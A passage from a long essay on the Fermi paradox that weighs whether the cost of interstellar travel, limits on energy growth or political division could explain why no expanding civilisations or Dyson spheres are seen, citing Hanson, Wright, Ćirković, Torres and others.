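A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, in 42 years, and its messages would take another four years to come back. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, that would leave more than 1,100 years to build the collectors before the delay outweighed the gain. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that robots could take Mercury apart in 31 years. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the launch would need only a hundredth of the energy, but the voyage would last 420 years. With a discount rate of 7 per cent, that would leave less than 150 years for building.

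Each extra light year adds ten years to the journey of a probe travelling at 0.1c and one year to the signal's return. So even if building took no time, investors at home could profit only from stars within about 110 light years at an annual discount rate of 3 per cent, or 46 light years at 7 per cent. Expansion could still continue beyond that distance, because each colony could make the same calculation about its own neighbours, and investors at home would need to pay only for the first step.

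### Smaller returns and faster growth at home

R is calculated from energy, but investors care about value. A civilisation that already uses all the light of its own star might gain little from discoveries made around a second one. If only a millionth of the first year's value reaches home, R falls from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁰. It falls by the same amount if research, fuel and failed attempts raise the mission's cost to a million times that of the probe's kinetic energy. But the longest delay depends on the logarithm of R, so each tenfold fall in R shortens it by only 76 years at 3 per cent, or 32 years at 7 per cent.

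| Share of the value that reaches home | Longest delay at 3% | Longest delay at 7% | Longest delay if investments at home double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1,210 years | 510 years | 53 years |
| One millionth | 760 years | 320 years | 33 years |
| One trillionth | 300 years | 130 years | 13 years |

Investors who discount at 3 per cent could profit from collecting energy at Hart's 100 nearest stars even if only a trillionth of it reached home, as long as the collectors took no more than about 80 years to build.

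A fast-growing home economy is a much greater obstacle to expansion. Robots that could enclose another star could enclose the home star first, without waiting for a voyage. If capital at home doubled every month, the mission would have to pay off within 53 months, which is too short even for light to reach the nearest star and return.

But such growth soon runs out of local resources. Humanity's energy use would equal the Sun's whole output after only about 45 doublings. That would take 45 years if energy use doubled every year, or about 1,060 years if it grew by 3 per cent a year. After that, returns at home should fall, unless the civilisation keeps finding better uses for the same energy.

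Hanson's model of competing colonists leads to the same order of events. In the cases Hanson could solve, the colonists whom selection favours leave only once growth at home slows. Hanson adds that later, richer expeditions could overrun anyone who left while the home economy was still growing fast. Opportunity cost is therefore a good reason to postpone expansion, perhaps by a thousand years, but that delay is short compared with the Galaxy's age of ten billion years.

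Once growth stops, the discount rate depends mainly on impatience and risk. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, expect both to be low in a mature civilisation, because it would have dealt with most threats to its survival and its members might be able to slow or pause their minds until the returns arrived. As Krugman's bond illustrates, pausing removes the tedium of waiting but doesn't recover the interest that other investments would have earned, so it helps only when there is little to invest in at home.

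Sandberg and colleagues also suggest a selection effect. Impatient civilisations do not begin projects that take millennia, so the civilisations that act on the largest scales would be patient.

### Who would collect the return

Even patient investors will not pay for a mission if they expect to lose the proceeds. A yearly wealth tax of 2 per cent makes them discount by at least 2 per cent a year, and the risk of war or revolution raises the rate further. But over long periods, even a small chance of stability matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the right rate is 3 per cent for ever, and a 10 per cent chance that institutions become stable enough to justify 0.1 per cent. The average discount factor after 1,000 years is about 0.037, nearly all of it from the stable case. At 3 per cent alone, it would be about 10⁻¹³. The economist Martin Weitzman applied this reasoning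 to climate change.

The colony might also keep everything it produces. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed system could defend itself for much less than an invasion would cost, so nobody at home could collect a debt by force. *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, a post written for the research firm Arb Research, suggests that a government could avoid this problem by sending machines to harvest a system's resources and ship them home without founding a settlement.

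Shipping resources home would use up part of the harvest, since moving it takes energy. Slow transport would use less, but it is an option only for a very patient civilisation. At a thousandth of the speed of light, cargo from the nearest star would take 4,200 years to arrive. Discounted at 3 per cent a year, it would be worth less than 10⁻⁵⁵ of its original value. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would keep about 1.5 per cent.

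A colony that nobody controls might still trade with the home system. Everyone at home would then benefit, including those who had paid nothing, which makes the colony a public good. People usually spend too little on public goods because each can wait for somebody else to pay. But the possible gain here is so large that one investor might pay for the whole mission. If ten billion people shared the first year's value equally, each would receive a million times the mission's cost. If only a millionth of the value reached home, each person's share would only equal the cost, even before discounting, and the free-rider problem would return. A government acting for all ten billion would still receive ten billion times what it spent.

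### Reasons that need no profit

Armstrong still expected people to go into space for other reasons, such as exploration, military advantage, tourism, prestige or escape. A commenter on his post gave the example of Polynesian settlement, where exploratory voyages cost perhaps a few per cent of the local economy. The settlers may have cared less about gaining another island than about having one to themselves, away from annoying neighbours.

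Ćirković argues that colonial empires, most clearly those of Spain and Portugal, have on balance cost more than they brought in. He takes this as evidence against interstellar expansion. But if he is right about the costs, these empires also show that powers expand even when it doesn't pay.

Insurance against disaster is another motive, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* puts as a formula. Let p be the probability of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, V the value of surviving it and c the cost of a backup at another star. The backup is worthwhile if

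pV > c

Accelerating a two-tonne probe to 0.1c takes about 10⁻¹⁶ of the energy a complete Dyson sphere collects in a year, so expansion can be worthwhile even if p is extremely small. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a habitat able to survive in space could also survive almost any disaster on Earth, and would be cheaper there. So p should include only disasters that shelters at home could not withstand. Even a civilisation spread across its planetary system would face a few of these, such as the death of its star or a war fought throughout the system.

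Expansion can serve some goals even if nothing is sent back. *Thoughts on space colonisation* mentions the possibility that future actors will want to create as many beings with good lives as they can. They would value energy collected around a distant star just as much whoever controlled it. They might also not discount that value, since Sandberg and colleagues cite the view that discounting makes sense for commodities but perhaps not for well-being itself.

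The astronomer Sergey Popov expects civilisations to hand their largest decisions to artificial intelligence, which would reject expansion for prestige or romance. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts this but argues that what is rational depends on the goal, so an AI that rejects expansion to build an empire might still approve it as a backup for the civilisation.

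### Corbet's modest Galaxy

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe*, suggests that civilisations stop exploring because their technology levels off and they lose interest. The proposal works as follows:

1. Every civilisation's technology reaches a plateau. It may be well ahead of ours, but includes no further leap as large as the harnessing of electricity, and Dyson spheres are impossible or pointless.
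2. The Galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000, most of them on this plateau.
3. Physical goods are not worth bringing home, so exploration yields only knowledge, and each new encounter adds less of it.
4. Self-replicating probes might turn dangerous. After perhaps 100 encounters, this fear outweighs the remaining curiosity and exploration stops.

Corbet argues that progress is already slowing, citing a finding that scientific papers and patents have become less disruptive and a slowdown in the improvement of computer chips. But a few decades of evidence from one planet cannot show how advanced technology will be after a million years. Building a swarm of solar collectors also seems to depend more on mass production at an enormous scale than on new physics.

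Such a plateau would greatly weaken the financial case. Suppose a colony could collect only as much sunlight as reaches the Earth, about 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules a year. In Corbet's example, exploration spreads at 0.001c, so reaching the nearest star takes 4,200 years. A two-tonne probe moving that slowly needs very little energy, so R would still be about 6 × 10¹⁰, but the mission would pay only at a discount rate below about 0.6 per cent a year.

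The argument from loss of interest is less convincing. Corbet models the Galaxy as a flat disc with 100,000 civilisations spread evenly through it. Each one meets its hundredth neighbour after about 1.85 million years, when it has explored out to 1,800 light years, or 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy. Together, 100,000 regions of that size have a hundred times the area of the Galaxy, so if civilisations visit most of the systems in their regions, an average star would have had visitors from about a hundred of them. Even if only one civilisation in a hundred explored, a given star would have about a 63 per cent chance of having had visitors. Boredom would limit how far each civilisation travels, but the Solar System would probably still have had visitors. They might have left long ago without leaving a trace.

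Corbet allows that civilisations might instead detect their neighbours' stray radio signals and lose interest before building any probes. He also notes what may be the argument's weakest point, its need for either enough civilisations to satisfy everyone's curiosity or no civilisation that wants to send self-replicating probes.

### Whether the cost would deter everyone

If the laws of physics limited technology, the same limit would apply to every civilisation and could restrain them all. Nobody has identified such a limit, though, and Corbet himself accepts that near-future technology might reach the nearest stars.

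Discount rates, property laws and curiosity differ between people and change over time, so an explanation based on them alone would be another case of the monocultural fallacy. Sending probes also takes a trivial share of a civilisation's resources once it has grown enough. The Sun emits the kinetic energy of a two-tonne probe at 0.1c in about 2.5 billionths of a second, so a civilisation that had enclosed its star would not need an important reason to send one.

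Opportunity cost also explains the absence of megastructures much less well than it explains Fact A. A civilisation that didn't go to other stars because it had better investments at home would, if its economy kept growing, eventually invest in collecting more of its own star's light. It would be a good candidate to build a Dyson sphere, unless its demand for energy stopped growing first.

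## Whether growth in energy use would stop

Nothing can grow by a steady percentage for long on an astronomical timescale. Several authors argue that energy use would stop growing early enough to explain why we see neither Dyson spheres nor visitors. Their argument depends on how much energy a civilisation would be using when growth stopped, and on whether it would also stop founding settlements.

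### How soon heat becomes a problem

Wright and colleagues noted in 2014 that humanity's energy supply had doubled in about 30 years. At that pace, the supply would equal all the sunlight that falls on the Earth after about 13 more doublings, or 400 years. If the energy came from a source other than sunlight, such as fusion, the planet would warm by about 50 K and become essentially uninhabitable.

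Serious trouble would start earlier. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use*, updated a forecast that the radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner had made in 1975. Von Hoerner assumed that energy use would grow by 7 per cent a year, as it then did in Western economies, and expected waste heat alone to warm the Earth by 1 K by about 2050. In fact energy use has grown by about 2.6 per cent a year since 1850, and by 2 per cent since 1975. Mullan and Haqq-Misra balanced the heat that the Earth radiates against the heat it receives:

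4πR²εσT⁴ = (1 − a)S + P

Here R is the Earth's radius, T its temperature and ε a factor for how well it radiates. S is the sunlight that arrives, 1.73 × 10¹⁷ watts, a is the share of it that the Earth reflects, 31 per cent, and P is the power people generate from sources other than sunlight. The calculation uses 12 K as the most warming that people could physically endure across the planet. Warming reaches that limit when P is 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than a thousand times present use. Solar power allows about three times as much, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

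| Threshold | Power (watts) | Year at 2% growth | Year at 2.6% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat starts to matter for the climate | 10¹⁶ | 2330 | 2260 |
| 12 K of warming, non-solar power | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2370 | 2290 |
| 12 K of warming, solar power | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 2430 | 2330 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.73 × 10¹⁷ | 2470 | 2370 |

If energy use somehow kept growing at 2.6 per cent a year, humanity would become a Type II civilisation in about 3140 and a Type III civilisation in 4030. The second date is impossible, since light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy.

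Mullan and Haqq-Misra suggest that the heat limit may stop civilisations' energy use from growing beyond around 10¹⁶ watts, roughly the Type I level. But this limit applies to energy used on a planet. Collectors and factories in space can radiate their heat away without warming the planet, so the limit is as much a reason to build a Dyson swarm as to stop growing. Mullan and Haqq-Misra themselves mention that starting a swarm soon might spare the Earth's ecosystem.

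Ashworth (2016), in *The Bottleneck Effect on Interplanetary and Interstellar Growth over the Coming Millennium*, objects to extending past trends in this way. Most future growth would have to happen in space, and the difficulty of getting there from Earth would hold it back. That could delay a swarm for a long time, though the bottleneck should matter less once industry in space can build from local material.

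### The light cage

In 2002 the engineer Colin McInnes asked how long a civilisation could keep growing if it spread outwards to make room. Suppose that it fills a sphere of radius R and needs its volume V to grow at a rate g. Then

V = (4/3)πR³

dV/dt = 4πR² × dR/dt = gV

dR/dt = gR/3

The edge therefore has to move faster as the sphere gets bigger. It reaches the speed of light, c, when

R = 3c/g

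If the volume a civilisation occupies grows by 1 per cent a year, the edge of its sphere must move at the speed of light once the radius reaches 300 light years, a limit McInnes called the light cage. A sphere that starts at the size of the Earth reaches it in about 8,000 years. The limit comes much sooner if the calculation counts habitable planets instead of volume, because nearly all of space is empty. Mullan and Haqq-Misra found that, with population growth of 0.87 to 1.23 per cent a year, people would reach a similar limit in 800 to 1,400 years, after filling on the order of 100,000 worlds.

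The distance to this limit is proportional to the speed of the ships. Wiley calculates that if the edge of the settled region can move at only 0.05c, the limit is 15 light years away, and only 52 stars lie within it. A ship from the home world could reach any of them directly, so spreading to other stars would hardly relieve a growing population even at the start.

McInnes thought that one of two things would follow. Population density would rise behind the edge until society collapsed, perhaps leaving it too poor in resources ever to try again. Or the civilisation would switch to logistic growth, which slows as the population N approaches the number K that its resources can support:

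dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K)

Exponential growth cannot continue forever. As Anders Sandberg pointed out in an early mailing-list post, *Re: accept no limits*, growth must eventually slow to the cube of time or less, because the volume within reach of light grows no faster. But the settled region can keep expanding after growth slows. If its radius is R and its edge moves outwards at speed v, the fastest growth rate it can support is 3v/R. At 0.05c and a radius of 1,000 light years, that is 0.015 per cent a year. A civilisation could accept this lower rate and continue outwards.

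According to Wiley, McInnes considered this possibility. He modelled a civilisation that grows exponentially at its frontier and logistically behind it, and found that it would fill the Galaxy in a few million years. McInnes doubted that it would keep expanding, but for a different reason, based on Landis's percolation model.

For a collapse to end the expansion, it would also have to spread from star to star. Wiley argues that too few people could travel for overcrowding to spread this way. In his example, each system launches one ship every 20 years with 200 colonists, divided among four neighbours, so each neighbour receives 50 of them. He admits that this seems very low. But a planet of ten billion people growing at 1 per cent a year adds 100 million people annually, ten million times as many as those ships would carry in a year. A society in collapse would probably also lose the ability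 to build starships, which would stop the collapse from spreading.

Other proposed limits apply only at much larger scales. Centauri Dreams (2017) suggests that a civilisation stagnates once it has expanded to the carrying capacity of its galaxy. A recent paper, whose abstract appears in Principium's *The Journals* (2026), argues that the Kardashev scale wrongly assumes endless growth, because gravity, the speed of light and limits on how much information a region can hold confine any civilisation to a finite range of sizes. The upper end of that range is the cosmic horizon, the distance beyond which nothing can ever reach us or be reached, so this limit would not prevent a civilisation from enclosing a star or filling a galaxy.

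### The sustainability solution

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, give the best-known version of the claim that growth itself is the problem. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The inference from absence assumes that civilisations expand exponentially, or at some similarly fast rate, as humans have.
2. On Earth, growth of this kind eventually uses resources faster than nature replaces them, so it ends in a slowdown or a collapse.
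3. Extraterrestrial civilisations plausibly face the same problem, whether on one planet, in one planetary system or across the Galaxy.
4. Those that slow down expand too slowly to have reached us.
5. Those that collapse leave nothing that we have noticed, even if they once filled the Galaxy.
6. The absence is therefore evidence only against civilisations that sustain fast growth, and slower or collapsed ones may exist.

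Human history supports the second premise, although more as a story of slowing down than of collapse. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues found that the population's growth rate had itself been rising in proportion to the population, from antiquity to the middle of the twentieth century. This gives

dN/dt = γ₀N²

and N becomes infinite after a time 1/(γ₀N). With γ₀ at 5 × 10⁻¹² a year and 3.7 billion people in 1972, von Hoerner put that moment 54 years later, in 2026. The year has come, and the Earth has a little over eight billion people. Birth rates fell as living conditions and education improved. Technology has also kept moving the limits. Harry Jones, in *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*, points out that population has grown so much since Malthus because productivity in farming and industry grew even faster.

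The argument fails at its fourth premise. Growth of 1 per cent a year may be unsustainable, but filling the Galaxy requires far less. If the number of settlements grew by 0.001 per cent a year, one settlement would become a hundred billion in about 2.5 million years. Even a doubling every 270 million years would fill the Galaxy within its present age. Haqq-Misra and Baum want "slower growth" to mean an even lower rate, but none of the human examples suggests one. They even say that a slow-growing civilisation could still colonise space, and recommend searching the Solar System for its probes.

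Wright and colleagues object that the sustainability solution rests on confusing growth within a settlement with growth in the number of settlements. A new colony uses the energy and materials of its own star, so every settlement in the Galaxy could have a stable population and constant energy use while their number kept rising. They compare this with the first human migrations out of Africa. Bands on foot could exhaust the land around them, but the number of bands still grew until people reached the best land within walking distance. As they argued against Newman and Sagan, a settlement also doesn't have to be crowded before it launches a ship.

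Haqq-Misra and Baum consider a civilisation that fills the Galaxy quickly and then lives sustainably. They reply that our failure to observe one suggests that this has not happened. That is true, but it assumes the absence that their solution is supposed to explain. Anyone who thinks civilisations are common still has to explain why none of them did this.

Haqq-Misra and Baum mention the !Kung San of the Kalahari as intelligent people who did not grow exponentially. Wiley answers that fast-growing societies were the ones that spread over most of the Earth, and that they did so without collapsing first. This is a fair point about who ends up with the territory, but a few centuries of rapid growth on one planet are weak evidence about whether anyone could sustain it for a million years.

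### How much energy is enough

A civilisation's energy use might stop growing at a comfortable level, long before it reached any physical limit. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that level for humans. It relies on a finding by Jackson and colleagues that well-being stops improving at about 75 gigajoules per person a year, or 2,400 watts of continuous power. It also assumes that solar panels deliver 5.4 watts per square metre of land, the present average.

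| Scenario | Energy per year (exajoules) | Share of Earth's land under panels |
|---|---|---|
| World use in 2022 | 604 | 2.4% |
| 10 billion people living well | 750 | 3% |
| 30 billion people living well | 2,250 | 8.9% |
| Upper case for the telescope calculation | 5,840 | 23% |

Even 30 billion people would need only about 7 × 10¹³ watts, or 0.04 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Kopparapu and colleagues conclude that Dyson spheres may be unnecessary, and that we may have found no large-scale engineering because advanced civilisations have no use for it. A planet using this much energy would also be very hard to spot. An eight-metre space telescope would need several hundred hours to detect solar panels covering 23 per cent of the land on an Earth-like planet 33 light years away.

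The calculation is a useful corrective to projections of endless growth, but it measures needs, and demand can keep growing after needs are met. World energy use in 2022 was already about 75 gigajoules per person, and Americans used nearly four times as much. The calculation is also based on human bodies and households, so it doesn't show how much power a society would want for computing, experiments or supporting minds very unlike ours.

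Kopparapu and colleagues ask more generally whether life tends to use as much energy as it can get or only what it needs for the best existence it can have. They think the second is probably favoured, because the environment always imposes thermodynamic limits. But those limits apply to both kinds of life, and a civilisation using 7 × 10¹³ watts would be using only a tiny fraction of its star's light. Its energy use would stop growing at that level only if everyone able to build more kept choosing not to.

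### Turning inward

Instead of collapsing or choosing to cap their energy use, civilisations might keep developing but put their effort into doing more with what they have. Ćirković contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads to get more resources, with a compact "city-state" that cares mainly about efficiency. The city-state's most important activity is computing, which distance slows. A signal crosses a sphere the size of the Earth's orbit in 17 minutes but takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so a computer there would be almost useless to a society that wanted to think as a unit.

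This is a good reason not to spread one closely connected society over several stars, but a much weaker reason not to start separate societies. Ćirković also objects on ethical grounds that colonists would contaminate or destroy any life they found, but many systems may have none.

He also expects efficient civilisations to be nearly invisible, because anything that escapes into space is waste, like the light that street lamps send into the night sky. This argument holds for visible light and radio leakage but not for waste heat, so a city-state that used all the light of its star would still glow in the infrared.

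A civilisation could make the glow of its waste heat colder. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (Ćirković and Bradbury, 2006) proposes that advanced civilisations migrate to the outer Galaxy, where lower temperatures make computing more efficient. The least energy needed to erase one bit of information is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, so a computer at 30 K can do ten times as much with each joule as one at 300 K. But a surface at 30 K radiates only a ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre. To use the whole output of a star like the Sun at that temperature, a civilisation would need a sphere about 170 times as wide as the Earth's orbit, and messages would take nearly two days to cross it. Such a civilisation would escape present surveys, but it would no longer be compact. To be both compact and cold, it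 would have to use only a small part of its star's light.

The futurist John Smart went further with the transcension hypothesis, which he set out in full in 2012. He argued that technology keeps becoming smaller, denser and more efficient, until civilisations live in conditions close to those of a black hole and disappear from view. If physics made this the best course for every civilisation, it would give the optimists the common cause they need. But nobody knows whether such an existence is possible, and it would explain why we see no sign of other civilisations only if no faction of any civilisation stayed behind.

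Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed a more specific mechanism in 2022. They treated a planet-wide civilisation as a single city whose demand for energy grows faster than its population. Like von Foerster's curve, this demand would become infinite at a finite date. Innovation can postpone that date, but each innovation has to come sooner than the last. Eventually the civilisation either collapses or recognises the danger and prioritises stability over growth, which they called "homeostatic awakening".

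This explanation answers one of Wright and colleagues' complaints, that proponents of sustainability rarely say what makes growth fail. But it depends on people exchanging ideas and goods quickly. Settlements separated by years of travel could not form one accelerating economy, so the crisis would have to strike every civilisation before it had a colony able to survive alone. An awakened civilisation might also keep the ability to send ships for millions of years, and it might prefer stability but still accept a second home.

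### Dyson spheres and Fact A

A ceiling on energy use explains the missing Dyson spheres better than it explains Fact A. Thirty billion people living well would use about two ten-trillionths of the Sun's output, while in most cases the infrared searches can detect a Dyson sphere only if it intercepts at least a few per cent of its star's light. If civilisations stopped increasing their energy use anywhere near the level of those thirty billion people, the searches would find nothing, however many civilisations there were.

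The same civilisation would still have enough energy to travel. At 7 × 10¹³ watts, it uses the equivalent of the kinetic energy of a two-tonne probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light in about four hours. Ashworth's ship for 10,000 people would take the civilisation's entire energy output for about 3,000 years. If people set aside 1 per cent of their energy for it, they could launch one every 300,000 years. That would strongly deter anybody who wants to see results, but it is still about a thousand times more often than would be needed to fill the Galaxy.

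Exceptions to a ceiling on energy use also matter less for the absence of Dyson spheres than for Fact A. One civilisation that kept expanding could have settled the Earth, so a ceiling explains Fact A only if it also prevents every civilisation from spreading, which comes close to the monocultural fallacy. A civilisation that exceeded the ceiling but stayed in its home system would enclose only one star, and we would probably have missed it. If a thousand civilisations in the Galaxy had done this, the 2024 Hephaistos search, which covered about one star in 20,000, would have had roughly a 5 per cent chance of including any of them.

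Collapse would hide a settled galaxy less well than a low limit on energy use would. Wright and colleagues imagine settlements that use energy quickly and collapse early, perhaps feeding their stars to black holes to release energy faster than starlight would. If each settlement used a hundred times its star's normal output for 1 per cent of the star's lifetime, the galaxy would on average give off as much waste heat as one whose settlements used all their starlight steadily. Such a galaxy would escape detection in the infrared surveys only if its settlements collapsed before using much energy, or if they rarely used much.

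## Whether political division prevents expansion or permits it

Political division could make it harder to organise a project the size of a star, but also harder to enforce a limit on expansion. Some authors expect rivalry to keep civilisations at home, or to destroy them after they leave. Others expect a united civilisation to forbid settlement, and a divided one to spread because nobody can stop it. Much depends on how long messages and ships take to travel between the parties.

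### Rival powers and hostile colonies

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling space would make human extinction more likely. Much of his argument concerns dual-use technology. Roy (2020) explains in a review of the book that anyone who can steer an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer one towards it. Space settlements would depend on fragile life-support systems, so their rulers would have to watch everyone closely. Deudney expects some settlements to become small totalitarian states, which might fight each other as Greek cities did. Fenwick (2022) adds the political part of the case in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*. No single government could rule such scattered settlements, their people would diverge physically and in their values, and the Earth, at the bottom of a deep gravity well, would be easy to hit and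 hard to defend.

Roy adds that a space shuttle moving at a tenth of the speed of light would be a planet killer, but this is too strong. A 100-tonne shuttle at that speed carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ joules, roughly one seven-thousandth of the energy of a ten-kilometre asteroid arriving at 20 kilometres per second. Ashworth's ten-million-tonne colony ship, travelling at a twentieth of the speed of light, would carry more than three times as much energy as the asteroid, so any neighbour able to send its 10,000 settlers could also cause a mass extinction.

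The philosopher Émile Torres extended this reasoning to interstellar settlement in a 2018 paper. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) summarises the argument: peace in a settled Galaxy would need what Thomas Hobbes called a Leviathan, an authority strong enough to stop its subjects from fighting. Nobody could build one across interstellar distances, so settlers could never rule out a catastrophic war.

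Torres argues in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) that colonies would evolve, or redesign themselves, into species that could hardly understand one another. Each would arm itself in case the others were hostile, and the others would take this as a threat, a spiral that political scientists call the security dilemma. Deterrence would also fail, because the victim of an attack might not know which of billions of species to strike back at.

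One objection is that distance also separates enemies. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that Hobbes's trap arises when people compete for the same scarce resources, which colonies 200 light years apart would not do. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković's reply to Torres, similarly argues that an invader would arrive after decades with only what it had carried, while the defenders could draw on a whole planetary system and destroy anything worth stealing. Billions of undefended stars would be easier targets. Ćirković also dismisses Torres's galaxy-destroying weapons, because pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy equivalent of the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns.

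Ćirković is right about plunder, but an attacker who acts out of fear does not need to capture anything. The defenders' advantage is large against slow weapons but may vanish against very fast ones. Suppose a colony 25 light years away launches a projectile at us. The light from the launch would reach us after 25 years. At 0.1c the projectile would arrive 225 years after the light, and at 0.5c it would arrive 25 years after, which might be enough time to put gravel in its path. At 0.99c we would have three months' warning.

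Even so, fear of war is a poor explanation for why we see no sign of expansion. Torres and Deudney are arguing about what humans should avoid, so they only need to show that disaster is a serious possibility. To explain the absence, war would have to end nearly every expansion, or the prospect of it would have to deter nearly every civilisation. Deudney does suggest that aliens either expanded and killed themselves or saw the danger and stayed at home. Fenwick objects that wars rarely kill everyone on both sides, so the victors would still be around. A security dilemma could also speed up expansion, since a faction that fears its rivals has a reason to claim nearby stars first.

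Rivalry is a more serious obstacle inside a single planetary system, where enemies are minutes or hours apart by radio and share one star. Torres's list of weapons includes "sun guns", which concentrate sunlight on a target. The owners of a complete Dyson sphere would need to redirect only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output to double the sunlight reaching the Earth. Other powers in the system would have good reason to block or sabotage its construction, and thin collectors spread around a star would be hard to protect. But a power that could not block its rivals' collectors might well build its own.

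### A government that forbids settlement

Hanson expects the opposite political condition to stop expansion. In Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he argues that a strong central government would be tempted to ban interstellar colonies:

1. Human organisations have grown from forager bands that enforced their own norms to states that coordinate many rules worldwide. A much stronger world government is likely within a few centuries.
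2. People will want it to manage economic competition, overpopulation and the drift of their descendants' values. These problems will become more pressing once artificial life speeds up natural selection.
3. An independent colony could drop the rules. Its population could explode, its values could change, and its industries could outcompete those at home. It would also lower the status of the central rulers.
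4. The government could try to keep colonies under tight control, but distance prevents it from approving their decisions in time. Colonists could not take part in government as equals without slowing everything down.
5. If a single colony escapes and keeps expanding, it undoes all the successes elsewhere. This becomes more likely as colonies multiply, spread out and gain better technology.
6. It is therefore simpler to allow no colonies beyond a distance the government can manage.

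This is a better explanation than a universal lack of interest, because it allows for people who want to leave. It also gives different species a similar reason for restraint, although each would still have to unite before anyone left. Hanson adds that a ban would leave its supporters at a great disadvantage if they ever met an expanding civilisation. He expects such a meeting to be perhaps a billion years away, and thinks people would easily ignore the prospect.

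The weakness is the fifth step, which applies to the ban itself. One commenter on Hanson's post noted that thousands of people a year have escaped from North Korea, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever. For a ban to have an even chance of lasting ten million years, the annual chance of a successful escape must stay below about one in 14 million. For a billion years, it must stay below about one in 1.4 billion.

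A ban on colonies would be harder to enforce if citizens had more energy. If a trillion people shared the output of a complete Dyson sphere equally, each would receive the kinetic energy of a two-tonne probe at 0.1c about every 40 minutes, so the government would have to watch every one of them. With the 2,400 watts that Kopparapu and colleagues consider enough for a good life, one person would need 12 million years to collect that much energy. A million people who pooled all their energy would still need 12 years, and the authorities would surely notice. A ban and a low ceiling on energy use would therefore support each other. A civilisation that banned colonies but enclosed its own star would find the ban much harder to enforce, and we might see its Dyson sphere.

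Deudney's remedy is for humanity to stay on Earth for at least a few centuries, and Fenwick complains that he says too little about the coercion this would take. Ćirković objects on moral grounds that if diversity is dangerous enough to justify a ban on settlement, that danger would also justify suppressing diversity at home, where enemies can reach each other far more easily. Neither objection shows that a ban would fail, since repressive governments exist. But if many citizens hate the ban, they have a reason to keep looking for a way out.

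### Why distance weakens control

Wright and colleagues start from a divided civilisation and expect it to spread, because nobody can control settlements that are too many light years away. Even European powers had to spend heavily on armies and fleets to keep control of some distant colonies, although a ship could cross the ocean in months. A species that settles several systems would therefore become what they call a "supercivilization", a collection of separate civilisations that share an origin but no common policy.

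They also doubt that a Dyson swarm needs a central plan. Many independent groups could each add collectors as their demand for energy grew, much as a city grows without a single designer. The groups would need some traffic rules, because collectors on crossing orbits would collide, and they would quarrel when one group's collectors shaded another's. These disputes over who gets the light could slow construction or end in war, but they do not give every group a reason to stop wanting more.

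Ćirković replies to Torres that communication delays of years or decades are comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if people live much longer than we do. But a letter from Rome usually reached even a distant province within months. The comparison is fairer within one planetary system. In ours, light takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars and about four hours to reach Neptune.

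### One settlement that wants to leave

A hypothetical civilisation spans 25 light years, with its government at one end and a restless settlement at the other. The government has forbidden further expansion, but the settlement prepares in secret and in year 0 launches a ship at 0.1c towards an uninhabited star ten light years further out.

The government sees the launch in year 25. Its order to turn back reaches the settlement in year 50, when the ship is already five light years away. The ship arrives in year 100. If the government sends a fleet as soon as it sees the launch, the outcome depends on the fleet's speed:

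| Speed of the fleet | Reaches the settlement | Reaches the new star | New colony's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | Year 275 | Year 375 | 275 years |
| 0.25c | Year 125 | Year 165 | 65 years |
| 0.5c | Year 75 | Year 95 | None |

The government can win this race only with ships almost five times as fast as the rebels', and only if it knows where they are going. In general, with the three places in a line, the fleet gets there first if

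D/c + (D + d)/v < d/u

where D is the distance from the government to the settlement, d the distance from the settlement to the new star, v the speed of the fleet and u the speed of the rebel ship. Even if the fleet could travel at the speed of light, the left-hand side would be 60 years. A rebel ship faster than about 0.17c would cover its ten light years in less than that, and no government fleet could overtake it.

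Neither war nor an order from the central government would solve the problem. The government could threaten to destroy the settlement, as Torres fears, but doing so would punish people who may have had nothing to do with the launch at least 75 years earlier. Every other settlement would also learn to arm itself or leave quietly. Hanson's ban has already failed, because the settlement exists. Wright and colleagues' conclusion applies to anything the government tries to do from a distance. Distance likewise stops investors at home from collecting a colony's debts.

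Enforcement would have to be in place beforehand. A garrison at the settlement could stop the ship on the launch pad without waiting for orders. But another commenter on Hanson's post asked why governors and soldiers would obey an authority that takes generations to replace or resupply them. A region 25 light years across contains about 25 stars, if they are spaced like those near the Sun. If each has a garrison with a 1 per cent chance per century of changing sides or failing, the chance that none does so in 1,000 years is about 8 per cent.

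Wright and colleagues show that a government cannot coordinate distant settlements, but settlements can behave alike without coordination if they all carry the same instructions. Machine guards that copied their orders exactly and checked each other for errors could apply one policy at every star without exchanging messages between stars. The policy would be very hard to change, because a correction from the capital would look much like an attempt to corrupt the guards.

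### Restraint agreed among species

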